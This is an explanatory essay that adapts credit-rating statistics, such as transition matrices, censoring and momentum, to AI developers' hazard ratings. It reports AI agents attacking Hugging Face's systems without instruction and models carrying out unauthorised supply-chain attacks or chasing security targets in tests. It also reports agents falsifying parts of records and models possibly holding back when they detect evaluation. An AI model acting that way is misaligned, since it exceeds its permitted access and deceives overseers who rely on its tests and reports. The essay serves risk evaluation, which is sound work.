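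If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has that ability, but a failure doesn't rule the ability out. The model might succeed with better tools, or it might be holding back. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Raters should therefore name the test and a deadline beforehand and, if the model has not succeeded by then, record "not confirmed by the deadline" instead of "incapable".

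An independent panel could weigh evidence that no single test captures. Such a panel would face conditions similar to those of METR's investigation, although that investigation did not rule on a rating. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record.

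OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants for future investigators, including complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run every model involved.

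Hindsight is also a problem, because a panel that knows about a break-in will tend to find the earlier warning signs obvious. One precaution is to show the panel only the evidence available on the rating date, without the rating itself, and ask which level it would have assigned.

For OpenAI's levels, confirmed capability is the best main outcome event because it is closest to how the levels are defined. Ziosi and colleagues contrast such capability thresholds with safety rules that limit risk directly. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. OpenAI's levels specify no such rate, so a year without disaster can neither confirm nor refute a rating of High. Realised harms belong in a separate record, so researchers can learn whether dangerous capabilities lead to harm. Panels are most useful for disputed cases.

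### Hazard before safeguards and risk after them

Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any protections, from residual risk, the level after them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to report both, as "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that, under the 2025 revision, separate Safeguards Reports cover the protections, and the company's Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk before a release.

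A single rating cannot match both a model's hazard without safeguards and its risk in public use, unless there is no hazard or the safeguards do nothing. If *h* is the chance that a model contributes to a specified harm without safeguards, and *s* is the share of that chance that safeguards remove, the residual risk is *h* × (1 − *s*). For example, if *h* is 20% and safeguards remove 95% of it, the residual risk is 1%. A rating of 20% would then be right about the hazard but look far too high if researchers checked it against harms in public use. The correct rating for public use, 1%, would greatly understate the risk from the unprotected model.

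Using ranks instead of probabilities does not solve this. If a second model has an *h* of 5% and safeguards that remove only 40% of it, its residual risk is 3%. This makes it riskier in use than the first model, although it is less hazardous without safeguards.

Something similar may be true of Sol and Astra. Astra is better at cyberattacks, but OpenAI reports that it refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with them. Sol refused 59%, so it let through nearly five times as many. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Astra could therefore easily be the safer model in public use despite its worse rating, at least against this kind of misuse.

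A model's unprompted behaviour complicates the comparison. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI found that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both tests may be sound, but they rank the models differently, and an estimate of residual risk has to take account of both.

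AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers disabled the cyber safeguards and that the results do not reflect performance with them on. The results can therefore be used to check a hazard rating, but not a claim that the public product is safe.

### Ratings that change their own outcome

Credit ratings also change outcomes, often for the worse. After a downgrade, lenders charge more, and the extra interest can push a struggling company into default. Some contracts include rating triggers, clauses that raise the interest rate or impose other costs when the rating falls. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of companies reported having them.

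Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, models the effect of ratings on default as a game between a company's owners and a rating agency. The owners decide when to default, and the agency wants only to be accurate. A rating is accurate if the company's chance of default over a set period falls within the range for its grade. Manso shows that more than one rating can be accurate for the same company, because a lenient rating keeps interest low and default unlikely, while a harsh one raises interest and makes default more likely.

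In Manso's main numerical example, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10% of the company's assets under the harsh rating and close to zero under the lenient one. Where several accurate ratings are possible, a small piece of bad news can also cause what analysts call a credit cliff, meaning a downgrade of several notches or an immediate default.

Raising an AI hazard rating normally has the opposite effect, because the developer adds protection in response. The invented figures below compare the two cases. In each, the better grade means a risk below 2% and the worse grade means 2% or more.

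| Rating given | Risk that the grade implies | What the rating leads to | Risk that results | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company: BB | Below 2% | Cheap loans | 1% | Yes |
| Company: B | 2% or more | Expensive loans | 4% | Yes |
| AI model: High | Below 2% | Ordinary safeguards | 5% | No |
| AI model: Critical | 2% or more | Much stronger safeguards | 0.5% | No |

Unlike the credit agency, which can choose between two accurate ratings, the AI rater has no accurate rating available. The fault is in the scoring, not the rater. If the grades refer to hazard before safeguards, raising a rating no longer makes it inaccurate, because stronger safeguards don't change that hazard. In the example, the model's hazard before safeguards must be at least 5%, so Critical is correct.

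The contrast with credit ratings has exceptions on both sides. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* cites evidence that companies appear to borrow less after a downgrade, which should make them safer. A Critical rating for an AI model might increase danger by showing thieves which model is worth stealing.

Raters may also hesitate to give a worse rating when they foresee its consequences. Manso cites a finding that agencies are reluctant to downgrade borrowers with rating triggers. A developer that rates its own model has a more direct reason to hesitate, since a higher hazard level can delay its product.

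### Four hard cases

Replacing a rated model with a successor does not make the old rating right or wrong. AISI tested Sol alongside the newer models, and Sol's failures fit its rating of High rather than Critical. Astra's successes are not evidence about Sol, but they do count in a series that tracks OpenAI as a developer, where researchers should compare each event with the rating in force that day. Harm from public use of the old model is harder to track after a replacement, because fewer people use it and it has fewer chances to do damage.

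A model may be unsafe even if its developer retires it without incident. If a rating covers two years and the model lasts eight months, researchers have seen only eight months without harm. The remaining sixteen months are censored, as they are for a borrower whose rating an agency withdraws. A developer may also withdraw a model because it has begun to look dangerous, and treating that as an ordinary retirement would make the remaining risk look too low. Retirement can also prevent later testing. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model and barred its researchers from using it, which was sensible security but makes outside checks harder.

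A count of harms is most misleading when prevention works. If Astra never contributes to severe harm, its Critical rating will look like a false alarm, even though the rating may be the reason no harm occurred. Tests with the safeguards off can show whether the hazard was real, and testers can study whether the safeguards work by attacking the protected model.

The Hugging Face break-in is a realised harm if the definition includes unauthorised access to another company's systems, but it fell far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. It is also evidence of capability. OpenAI concluded at the time that the "theoretical capabilities" seen in tests apply in real-world settings, which fits Sol's High rating. On 7 August, after the break-in, OpenAI still described Sol as High, not Critical.

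The research model is the harder part of the case. The agents found unknown flaws and combined them to attack a real company without being told to, which comes close to the new kinds of attack that OpenAI's Critical level describes. There are also reasons against a Critical rating. Hugging Face may not have been a hard enough target, and hundreds of agents pooled their work, while OpenAI rates models, not groups of agents. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had placed at Critical, so it had not rated the research model at that level. Whether it should have is a good question for a panel.

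OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards, but the test environment's isolation was also a safeguard, and it failed. OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in, and that the standard ChatGPT set-up can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These claims come from the company's own tests, run after the break-in on a different configuration from the one that failed.

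A usable entry for the break-in would give 11 July as the date of the event and 21 July as the date OpenAI disclosed its part. It would name both models, state that the production safeguards were off and the network isolation was on, and count the break-in as one event rather than 700.

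## Transition matrices: how often ratings move

A transition matrix is a table showing the probability of moving from each rating to every other rating within a set period, usually a year. *Stability of ratings transitions* (Nickell, Perraudin and Varotto, 2001) presents one built from Moody's ratings between 1970 and 1997. Of the borrowers rated Baa at the start of a year, 89.1% were still rated Baa at the end, 5.4% had moved up to A, 4.4% had moved down to Ba and 0.1% had defaulted.

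A transition matrix for AI hazard ratings would show, for example, how likely a developer rated High is to reach Critical within a year. Credit researchers can estimate a matrix by counting the borrowers that moved, or by dividing the number of moves by the time borrowers spent at each rating. The two methods can give very different estimates from the same rating histories, especially for rare moves and ratings that last only a few weeks.

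### Counting borrowers

The older method follows a cohort, meaning all the borrowers that hold a given rating on 1 January. If the cohort has *N* borrowers and *n* of them end the year at a particular new rating, the estimated probability of that move is *n*/*N*. For example, if 200 borrowers start at BB and 10 of them end the year at B, the estimate is 5%.

If every starter has the same independent chance *p* of making the move, the probability of the observed result is proportional to *p*^*n* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *n*). This is greatest when *p* = *n*/*N*, so *n*/*N* is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. For several years of data, *Confidence sets for continuous-time rating transition probabilities* (Christensen, Hansen and Lando, 2004) adds up the movers and the starters over all the years before dividing, so years with more borrowers count for more.

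The cohort method leaves out what happens between one January and the next. Berd (2009) points out in *Dynamic Estimation of Credit Rating Transition Probabilities* that a company downgraded after 11 months at A counts the same as one downgraded after a single month there. The method also gives a probability of zero to any move that no company made, however plausible.

### Counting time

The continuous-time method uses exact dates. It divides the number of moves from one rating to another by the total time borrowers spent at the first rating, called their time at risk. If borrowers spend a combined 190 years at BB and make 10 moves to B, the rate is 10/190, or about 0.053 a year.

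This is also a maximum-likelihood estimate. If borrowers leave a rating at a constant rate λ, each has an e^(−λ*t*) chance of staying for *t* years. The probability of seeing *n* moves in *T* years at risk is then proportional to λ^*n* × e^(−λ*T*), which is greatest when λ = *n*/*T*.

A rate, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1. A borrower that leaves its rating at a rate of 0.5 a year has a 39% chance of leaving within a year, because 1 − e^(−0.5) is 0.39.

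The rates for all the possible moves form a table called a generator. Each entry on its diagonal is minus the sum of the other rates in the row, so every row adds up to zero. If Λ is the generator, the transition matrix for *t* years is the matrix exponential:

P(*t*) = exp(Λ*t*) = I + Λ*t* + (Λ*t*)²/2 + (Λ*t*)³/6 + …

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every borrower's rating unchanged. The calculation is easier to picture with the year divided into days. The matrix for one day is very nearly I + Λ/365, and multiplying 365 of these together gives the matrix for the year. Each multiplication lets a borrower that moved on an earlier day move again, so the result includes every route from one rating to another.

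The calculation assumes that the rates stay constant and that future movement depends only on the present rating, not on how the borrower reached it (the Markov property). Credit ratings violate both assumptions to some extent.

### Twenty firms and two answers

*Analyzing rating transitions and rating drift with continuous observations* (Lando and Skødeberg, 2002) compares the methods on a small invented example of twenty firms. Ten start the year at A and ten at B, and three of them change rating.

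| Firms | What happens during the year | Years at A | Years at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Stay at A | 9.000 | 0 |
| 1 | Falls from A to B after one month | 0.083 | 0.917 |
| 1 | Rises from B to A after two months | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 1 | Defaults from B after six months | 0 | 0.500 |
| 8 | Stay at B | 0 | 8.000 |
| 20 | Total | 9.917 | 9.583 |

The rate from A to B is 1/9.917, or 0.1008 a year. The rates from B to A and from B to default are both 1/9.583, or 0.1043. Lando and Skødeberg print 0.10909 for both, but the histories they describe give 0.1043. No firm defaulted directly from A, so the rate from A to default is zero. The matrix exponential turns these rates into the probabilities below.

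| Rating at the start | Method | A after a year | B after a year | Default within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cohort | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| A | Continuous time | 90.87% | 8.66% | 0.48% |
| B | Cohort | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| B | Continuous time | 8.96% | 81.61% | 9.43% |

The cohort method estimates that A-rated firms have no chance of default, while the continuous-time method estimates about one chance in 200. The difference comes from firms that fall to B and then default in the same year. Multiplying the downgrade rate by the default rate for B-rated firms, then halving the result because the default has to come after the downgrade, gives 0.1008 × 0.1043 / 2, or 0.53%. Later terms of the series account for firms that leave A or B in other ways and reduce the estimate to 0.48%.

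No A-rated firm in the example defaulted, so the 0.48% is inferred from how B-rated firms behave. The estimate is right only if a firm that has just fallen to B is no more likely to default than one that has been rated B for years. That is a strong assumption, but it is easier to defend than a default probability of exactly zero.

The choice of method also matters in real data. Lando and Skødeberg applied both methods to S&P's ratings from 1988 to 1998. For firms rated CCC, the chance of default within a year was 20.5% by the cohort method and 37.6% by the continuous-time method. Many firms fall to CCC during the year and default before the next January, so they never belong to a CCC cohort. Aldermoor Ferries, which spent five weeks at CCC between two Januaries, would be one of them. The continuous-time method includes it, counting one default in about a tenth of a year at CCC.

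Part of the gap may arise because Lando and Skødeberg put C and CC ratings in the CCC group, and nearly all of those ended in default or withdrawal. The continuous-time estimate was also slightly lower for B-rated firms, at 4.4% against 5.0%. Firms that go from B through CCC to default within a year probably fall faster than the average CCC firm, and a model with constant rates doesn't account for this.

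An investor who holds CCC bonds on 1 January can reasonably use the cohort figure, since it describes firms still rated CCC on that date. The continuous-time figure is better for a company that has just fallen to CCC. Exact dates matter even more for AI hazard ratings, because a developer may release and replace a model between one January and the next.

### When observation stops early

Borrowers often leave the records because their ratings are withdrawn, not because they default. In Nickell and colleagues' data, the yearly chance of a withdrawal was 4% for borrowers rated Aaa and just over 10% for those rated B. Berd's table of rating events treats both withdrawn ratings and ratings still in force when the study ends as right-censored, meaning that the researcher knows the minimum time the rating lasted but not what would have come next.

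Agencies handle censoring differently in their cohort tables. ECRL (2024), a small rating agency, lists a withdrawn rating as "withdrawn" in that year's table and excludes the borrower afterwards. Nickell and colleagues leave out withdrawn ratings altogether, and cite a finding that only about 13% of withdrawals might reflect a change in the borrower's credit.

Lando and Skødeberg draw the opposite conclusion from the same finding. If most withdrawals have nothing to do with risk, researchers should keep the time before a withdrawal, because it is good evidence that the borrower did not default during that time. Suppose ten firms start at B, one defaults after six months, and another repays its debts and leaves after nine months.

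- A cohort estimate that drops the firm that left gives 1/9, or 11.1%.
- A cohort estimate that treats it as a survivor gives 1/10, or 10%.
- The continuous-time rate is 1/9.25, which gives a 10.2% chance of default within a year.

The third estimate uses only the nine months that the researcher observed. It still assumes that withdrawal is unrelated to a firm's risk. If firms tend to leave when they are in trouble, all three estimates are too low, and correcting them requires information about what happened to those firms afterwards.

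OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, so its persuasion ratings can count towards time at risk only until then. On the same day, it abolished the levels Low and Medium in its other ratings. Berd had a similar problem when Moody's split its letter grades into numbered ones. He treats each older letter rating as partly censored, since it could have stood for any of three numbered grades, and gives the three equal weight. A researcher could treat OpenAI's "below High" as either Low or Medium in the same way, but equal weights would be a poor choice because by 2025 almost any capable model would have been at least Medium.

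### Yearly matrices without a generator

Someone who has only a published yearly matrix may want to recover the generator, for example to find the probabilities for one month. This requires taking the matrix logarithm, the reverse of the matrix exponential, and sometimes the result is not a valid generator.

The cohort matrix for the 20 firms is such a case. Berd takes its logarithm and gets a rate of −0.0063 for the move from A to default, which is meaningless because firms cannot make fewer than zero moves. The negative rate comes from the zero in the matrix. If A-rated firms can fall to B and B-rated firms can default, then constant rates must produce some defaults among firms that started at A, and only a negative direct rate from A to default could cancel them out.

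Researchers call this the embedding problem. It also occurs in real matrices, including a well-known one based on more than 20 years of Moody's data, in which Berd had to overwrite several negative entries by hand. Such repairs usually change the probabilities very little. Estimating the generator directly from dated histories is better because it avoids the problem: the exponential of a valid generator is always a valid matrix. If AI raters published only yearly summaries, nobody else could use this method.

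### When nobody has seen the event

For the highest credit grades, and for catastrophes caused by AI, researchers may have no events at all. They can still work out how large the risk might be, by generalising the earlier calculation for 12 models rated High. For a yearly probability θ and *N* independent company-years, setting (1 − θ)^*N* equal to a small number α, such as 5%, and solving for θ gives the upper bound:

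θ = 1 − α^(1/*N*)

If θ were any larger, the clean record would be too unlikely to believe. Christensen and colleagues apply the formula to Moody's top three grades from 1995 to 1999, when none of the companies in them defaulted. The first row of the table is an AI example, added for comparison.

| Observed without an event | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 model-years (invented) | 13.9% a year |
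| 189 company-years at Aaa | 1.57% a year |
| 635 company-years at Aa | 0.47% a year |
| 2,277 company-years at A | 0.13% a year |

Twenty model-years without an event therefore cannot rule out a yearly risk of one in eight. The formula also assumes that model-years are independent, but successive models from one developer share training methods and safeguards, so the bound may be too low. If the 20 model-years carried only as much information as five independent ones, the upper bound on yearly risk would be 45%.

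The credit figures also show a flaw in the method. Aaa companies are safer than A companies, but their bound is twelve times as high because there are fewer of them. The formula uses only the number of company-years, so it does not account for the several lower grades an Aaa company nearly always falls through before it defaults.

Christensen and colleagues estimate a generator and then simulate 500 artificial datasets from it, in which each company has the same starting rating and observation period as in the real data. They re-estimate the default probabilities from each dataset and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. This procedure, called a bootstrap, gives much narrower ranges than the simple formula.

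The method works because companies in the lower grades do default, so every step from Aaa to default has some data. For severe harm from AI, researchers can count moves from High to Critical, but if no model at any level has caused severe harm, they can't estimate a rate for the final step and must fall back on the simple bound. If the outcome is a confirmed capability, which happens more often, every step can have data.

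### Recessions and industries

Nickell and colleagues tested whether one matrix fits all periods. For each G7 country, they sorted the years from 1970 to 1997 into thirds by growth in national output, and treated all other countries as one group. They then built a separate matrix for each third.

| Rating at the start of the year | Default within a year, weakest growth | Middle third | Strongest growth |
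|---|---|---|---|
| Ba | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| B | 9.4% | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Caa | 23.1% | 19.6% | 12.6% |

A B-rated borrower was about twice as likely to default in a weak year as in a strong one. Investment-grade borrowers had more rating changes in general in weak years, but their default rate changed little.

Industries also differed. Among borrowers rated Baa, 89.9% of industrial companies but only 75.1% of banks kept their rating for a year. Some of these comparisons are based on very little data. The matrix for banks gives a 50% chance of default at Caa, but that row comes from two observations.

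Splitting the data can also mislead when the groups differ in more than one way. Nickell and colleagues therefore fitted an ordered probit model, in which each borrower has a hidden score and a set of cut-offs determines which rating that score gives it next year. A weak economy, or being a bank, shifts the score. A borrower rated Aa keeps its rating if its score stays within a band 3.70 standard deviations wide. A borrower in the middle of the band is 1.85 standard deviations from the lower edge and has about a 3.2% chance of a downgrade. A weak economy moves it a quarter of a standard deviation closer to that edge, which raises the chance to about 5.5%.

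For each starting grade, the model needs only one number for the effect of a weak economy, while a separate matrix needs a whole new row. The model also showed that American banks were not much more prone to rating changes than other American companies. Banks as a group had looked unstable partly because more of them were foreign, and some foreign borrowers had volatile ratings. A comparison of AI developers could mislead in the same way if, say, one developer had most of its ratings in cybersecurity, where levels have risen quickly.

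A more recent paper, Kalkbrener and Packham's *A Markov approach to credit rating migration conditional on economic states* (2024), builds the economy into the matrix by tracking the rating and the state of the economy together. The model assumes that the two together have the Markov property. Ratings alone usually lack it, because a borrower's past ratings give clues about the economy. In the paper's constructed example, a borrower with the best rating has a 98% chance of keeping it if the economy goes from neutral to good, and a 17% chance if the economy goes from neutral to bad.

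### Rates that rise with AI capability

These methods work for credit because good and bad economic years recur, so a researcher can average over a whole cycle or estimate a separate matrix for each kind of year. AI capability has so far only increased, so no past period is representative of future conditions.

Suppose the rate of moving from High to Critical is 0.1 in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third, with equal time at risk in each. The constant-rate estimate is the average, 0.23, which implies a 21% chance of moving within a year. If the doubling continues, the true rate in the fourth year is 0.8 and the chance is 55%. More data from the first year would make the estimate worse, because it would lower the average further below the fourth-year rate.

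Fixed thresholds add to the problem. Credit ratings are mainly rankings, so a general improvement in companies' finances need not move everyone to AAA. But OpenAI's levels describe particular abilities, so more models will reach the same threshold as they improve. Unless OpenAI adds a level, its ratings will eventually accumulate at Critical, leaving no transitions for the matrix to measure.

Lando and Skødeberg describe the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which does not require constant rates. It builds a matrix for each date on which a firm changes rating and multiplies the matrices in date order. Among the 20 firms, one of the ten at A falls to B, then one of the eleven now at B rises, and then one of the remaining ten at B defaults. The default probability for A is therefore 1/10 × 10/11 × 1/10, or 0.91%, nearly double the constant-rate figure. The difference shrinks with more data. In S&P's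 ratings for 1997, the two estimates for CCC were 30.2% and 30.4%.

This estimator accurately describes how the rates changed in the past, but it doesn't forecast them. To do that, a researcher has to specify what drives the rates, for instance by making them depend on a measure of the best models' capability, much as Kalkbrener and Packham make them depend on the economy. The forecast would then apply that relationship to capabilities nobody has yet observed, which is a much bigger extrapolation than applying a credit model to another recession.

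### An earlier transfer to ESG ratings

Researchers have also applied these methods to ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. In their master's thesis, *Migration Patterns of ESG Ratings*, Frisk and Kristensen (2022) applied both the cohort and the continuous-time method to ratings from MSCI, the largest provider. They found signs that ESG ratings also lack the Markov property. In *ESG and Credit Rating Correlations*, Balasirishwaron, Duponcheele and Perraudin (2022) estimated matrices for Refinitiv's ESG ratings, using the 1,050 companies that also had credit ratings from Moody's.

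ESG ratings also drift in one direction. Balasirishwaron and colleagues found that upgrades generally outnumbered downgrades. *ESG ratings in motion*, by Vasenin, Shanaev and colleagues, counts 2,100 upgrades and 813 downgrades by MSCI between 2017 and 2021. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) reports 20,588 upgrades and 10,944 downgrades among 129,702 yearly company ratings that MSCI's committees reassessed, so fewer than a quarter changed.

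Transition matrices can be calculated for ESG ratings in the same way as for credit ratings, but the results don't mean the same thing. A credit matrix has a column for default, an event outside the agency's control. An ESG matrix has no such column because there is no clean way to check whether an ESG rating is correct. If ratings drift upward, the matrix can't be used to tell whether companies improved or the rater became more generous. A matrix of AI hazard levels has the same weakness unless it includes an outcome event comparable to default.

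Unlike credit agencies, ESG providers have also rewritten past ratings after changing their methods. The rewritten series suited Balasirishwaron and colleagues, who wanted a single consistent method, but it would be useless for finding out what investors knew at the time. AI raters who revise their methods should keep the original ratings and publish any recalculated series separately.

### A small matrix for AI

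In an invented example, twelve series each cover one developer in one domain for two years. As before, each series records the highest level reached so far. Eight start below High and four at High.

Three of the eight that start below High move up to High, after 6, 10 and 18 months. The rater discontinues a fourth after 14 months, and the other four do not move. One of the four that start at High moves to Critical after 10 months.

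Together, the series spend 12 years below High and make three moves up to High, so the rate of that move is 3/12, or 0.25 a year. They spend 10 years at High, including the time after those three moves, and one moves to Critical, so that rate is 1/10, or 0.1 a year. The matrix exponential gives the following one-year probabilities.

| Level at the start | Below High after a year | High after a year | Critical after a year |
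|---|---|---|---|
| Below High | 77.9% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| High | 0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No series went from below High to Critical, but the matrix gives this a 1.1% chance, for the same reason that A-rated firms had a chance of default. The zeros on the lower left follow from the rule of recording the highest level so far, so they aren't evidence of whether hazards can fall.

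The cohort method gives slightly different results. It leaves out the discontinued series in its second year and counts three movers among 13 starters below High, for a probability of 23.1%. It counts one mover from High to Critical among nine starters, or 11.1%.

The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the methods. With one move in 10 years at risk, the standard 95% range for the rate is 0.003 to 0.56 a year, so the chance of going from High to Critical within a year could be anywhere from 0.3% to 43%. Even for the move from below High to High, which has more data behind it, the range is 5% to 52%. A table without these ranges would greatly overstate the precision of the estimates.

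### Remedies for scarce data

Christensen and colleagues would have had to estimate 462 probabilities to use all 21 of Moody's grades, so they merged the grades into eight categories, including default, which left 56. Balasirishwaron and colleagues similarly reduced Refinitiv's 12 grades to four. Berd warns that merging also discards evidence, since moves within a merged category no longer count. He prefers to keep the grades and simplify the pattern of moves. He assumes that a hidden rating moves one notch at a time and that the agency reveals it only at intervals, which cuts the number of unknowns from 289 to 33. AI scales with three levels leave almost no room for merging.

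The invented matrix already pools the 12 series, because it applies the same transition rates to all of them. The ordered probit model pools more carefully by letting groups differ in a few specified ways. Pooling ratings from different companies is riskier, since OpenAI's High and Anthropic's ASL-3 do not mean the same thing.

**Prior distributions.** A researcher can state a belief about the rate before looking at the data and then update it. The simplest method treats the belief as imaginary data. If the prior counts as *k* moves in *S* years, and the real data contain *n* moves in *T* years, the combined estimate is (*k* + *n*)/(*S* + *T*). For moves from High to Critical, a prior of one move in five years raises the estimated rate from 1/10 to 2/15, or 0.133.

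**Time weighting.** Berd gives old evidence less weight, halving the weight after a fixed period called the half-life. The choice of half-life makes a large difference. With a half-life of 20 years, his estimate in January 2005 gave companies rated Baa2 a 9.8% chance of default within ten years. With a half-life of three years, his estimate in January 2003, just after a wave of downgrades, was 17.6%. He finds that the best half-life is close to the length of the forecast, but a half-life of one year leaves too few events for a reliable estimate.

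Applied to the invented data, the remedies give these rates for the move from High to Critical:

| Approach | Yearly rate | What the researcher has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.100 | The rate is constant and the same for all series |
| Merge High and Critical | None | The difference between the levels does not matter |
| Pool with the move from below High to High | 0.182 | Developers climb both steps equally fast |
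| Prior worth one move in five years | 0.133 | The prior is reasonable |
| Half-life of one year | 0.078 | Recent evidence is the better guide |

Weighting recent data more heavily to account for rising capability lowers the estimate here, but only because the single move happened 14 months before the end of the observation period. It also reduces the data from 10 years at risk to the equivalent of 5.7. The weighted estimate always lags behind a trend. If the true rate doubles every year and the weights' half-life is one year, the estimate settles at half the current rate.

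A prior is the most transparent of these remedies for AI hazard ratings, because it turns the researcher's assumption into a number that others can change. Someone who expects one move in two years gets a rate of 0.167 moves a year from the same data, and someone who expects one in 20 years gets 0.067. With 50 moves in 500 years at risk, their estimates would be 0.102 and 0.098, so the choice between these priors would matter little. Until there is that much data, anyone who publishes an AI transition matrix should print the number of moves and the time at risk beside every rate, so that readers can apply their own priors.

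## Ratings momentum: whether one change predicts the next

Ratings have momentum if, after one rating change, another in the same direction becomes more likely. Momentum is one way the Markov property, which transition matrices rely on, can fail. For example, Aldermoor Ferries fell to B- in May 2024 and to CCC eight months later. If ratings have momentum, investors who knew about the first downgrade had more reason to expect the second than investors who knew only that the company was rated B-.

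Momentum affects estimates of risk, because most companies that default do so after a series of downgrades. Momentum may also be a sign that a rater was slow to use information it already had.

### A faulty test and a better one

The obvious test is whether firms' next rating change after a downgrade is more often down or up. A 1993 Moody's study by Carty and Fons found that a second downgrade within a year was significantly more common than an upgrade. Lando and Skødeberg argue that even a rating system with no memory can produce this result.

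Some grades have more downgrades than upgrades. In S&P's data for 1988 to 1998, A-rated firms moved down at a rate of 0.056 a year and up at 0.015, so about four in five changes from A were downgrades. At BB, fewer than half were. A test of whether a downgrade is followed more often by another downgrade than by an upgrade would therefore tend to show momentum at A and the opposite at BB, even if earlier changes had no effect.

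The test would be useless for a series that records each AI developer's highest level so far, because every change in such a series is for the worse.

Lando and Skødeberg instead compare firms that hold the same grade but reached it from different directions. If firms that fell to BBB and firms that rose to BBB are equally likely to have a downgrade next, there is no momentum, however common downgrades are. The comparison uses a hazard regression, a model of how a firm's characteristics change the rate of an event:

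λ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × e^(*bZ*)

Here *Z* is 1 if the firm fell to its present grade and 0 if it rose to it, and λ₀(*t*) is the downgrade rate for firms that rose. Without momentum, *b* is zero. If *b* is 1.1, firms that fell have three times the downgrade rate of firms that rose. The rate λ₀ can vary freely over time, so a recession that raises every firm's downgrade rate is not mistaken for momentum.

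Researchers can estimate *b* without knowing λ₀. For each downgrade, they look at all the firms that held the same grade as the downgraded firm just before the change. Suppose there were ten, and four of them had reached that grade through an earlier downgrade. Without momentum, the chance that the downgraded firm is one of those four is 40%. If an earlier downgrade triples the rate, the chance is (4 × 3)/(4 × 3 + 6), or 67%. Researchers choose the value of *b* that makes the observed downgrades most probable.

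### Strong momentum down, little up

Lando and Skødeberg applied this test to S&P's ratings from 1981 to 1997, looking only at one-grade moves up or down. The table converts some of their estimates into ratios. A ratio of 1 means no momentum, and an asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Present grade | Downgrade rate of firms that fell to the grade, relative to firms that rose to it | Upgrade rate of firms that rose to the grade, relative to firms that fell to it |
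|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| A- | 3.3 | 1.3* |
| BBB+ | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| BBB | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| BBB- | 3.0 | 1.2* |
| BB | 1.2* | 0.9* |
| B+ | 2.7 | 1.9 |

An earlier downgrade roughly tripled the downgrade rate in several grades, and Lando and Skødeberg report a significant effect in 14 of 17. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 4.8 times the usual rate for BBB-. For B, the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, which does not fit the high significance they report. Upgrades showed a strong effect in only four grades.

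Among financial firms, downward momentum disappeared between BB- and BBB-. Lando and Skødeberg suggest that banks with such ratings struggle to compete and often merge or sell themselves before a second downgrade.

Dos Reis, Pfeuffer and Smith (2018), in *Capturing Model Risk and Rating Momentum*, repeated the test on Moody's ratings of 17,097 entities from 1987 to 2017. They also found downward momentum and no significant upward momentum, but their coefficient of 0.33 for downward momentum implies a downgrade rate only 39% higher. They merged Moody's numbered grades into letter grades, which hides small successive downgrades and may explain part of the difference.

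Lando and Skødeberg found that the longer a firm had held its rating, the less likely it was to move in either direction. At BBB, each further year cut the downgrade rate by about 43% and the upgrade rate by about 23%, assuming they measured time in years. They suggest that agencies dislike moving a rating by more than one notch at a time, so firms in steep decline pass quickly through the intermediate grades.

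The same pattern can arise without any such habit. Suppose half the firms in a grade are unstable and leave at a rate of 0.5 a year, while the other half leave at 0.1. The average rate starts at 0.3. After three years most of the unstable firms have left, and the average among the remaining firms is 0.19, although no firm has become more stable. Unstable firms are also more likely to have had a recent downgrade, so hidden differences between firms can look like momentum.

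### How long the effect lasts

Fledelius, Lando and Nielsen (2004), in *Non-Parametric Analysis of Rating Transition and Default Data*, measured how quickly momentum fades. Using Moody's ratings of US companies from 1986 to 2002, they grouped firms with the same rating by their previous rating change, the calendar date and the number of months since that change. Many groups were tiny, so they smoothed the estimates by including data from nearby dates and durations.

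Firms upgraded to Baa1 (equivalent to BBB+) had very few downgrades in the first 10 to 20 months. Firms downgraded to Baa1 had a higher and fairly constant downgrade rate for the first 25 to 30 months, after which the gap disappeared. In the four grades that Fledelius and colleagues studied, the effect of the previous rating change disappeared after 20 to 30 months.

They attribute the pattern mainly to agencies' reluctance to reverse a recent change. If agencies were instead spreading a large downgrade over several small ones, the downgrade rate should peak just after the first step and then decline. This peak and decline appeared clearly only at Baa2.

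They also found that firms with no earlier rating change on record had about as few downgrades as firms that had been upgraded. An agency's reluctance to reverse a recent upgrade explains this poorly, because these firms had no upgrade to reverse. However, many of them were still at their first rating, which may make them unusual in other ways.

### Excited states

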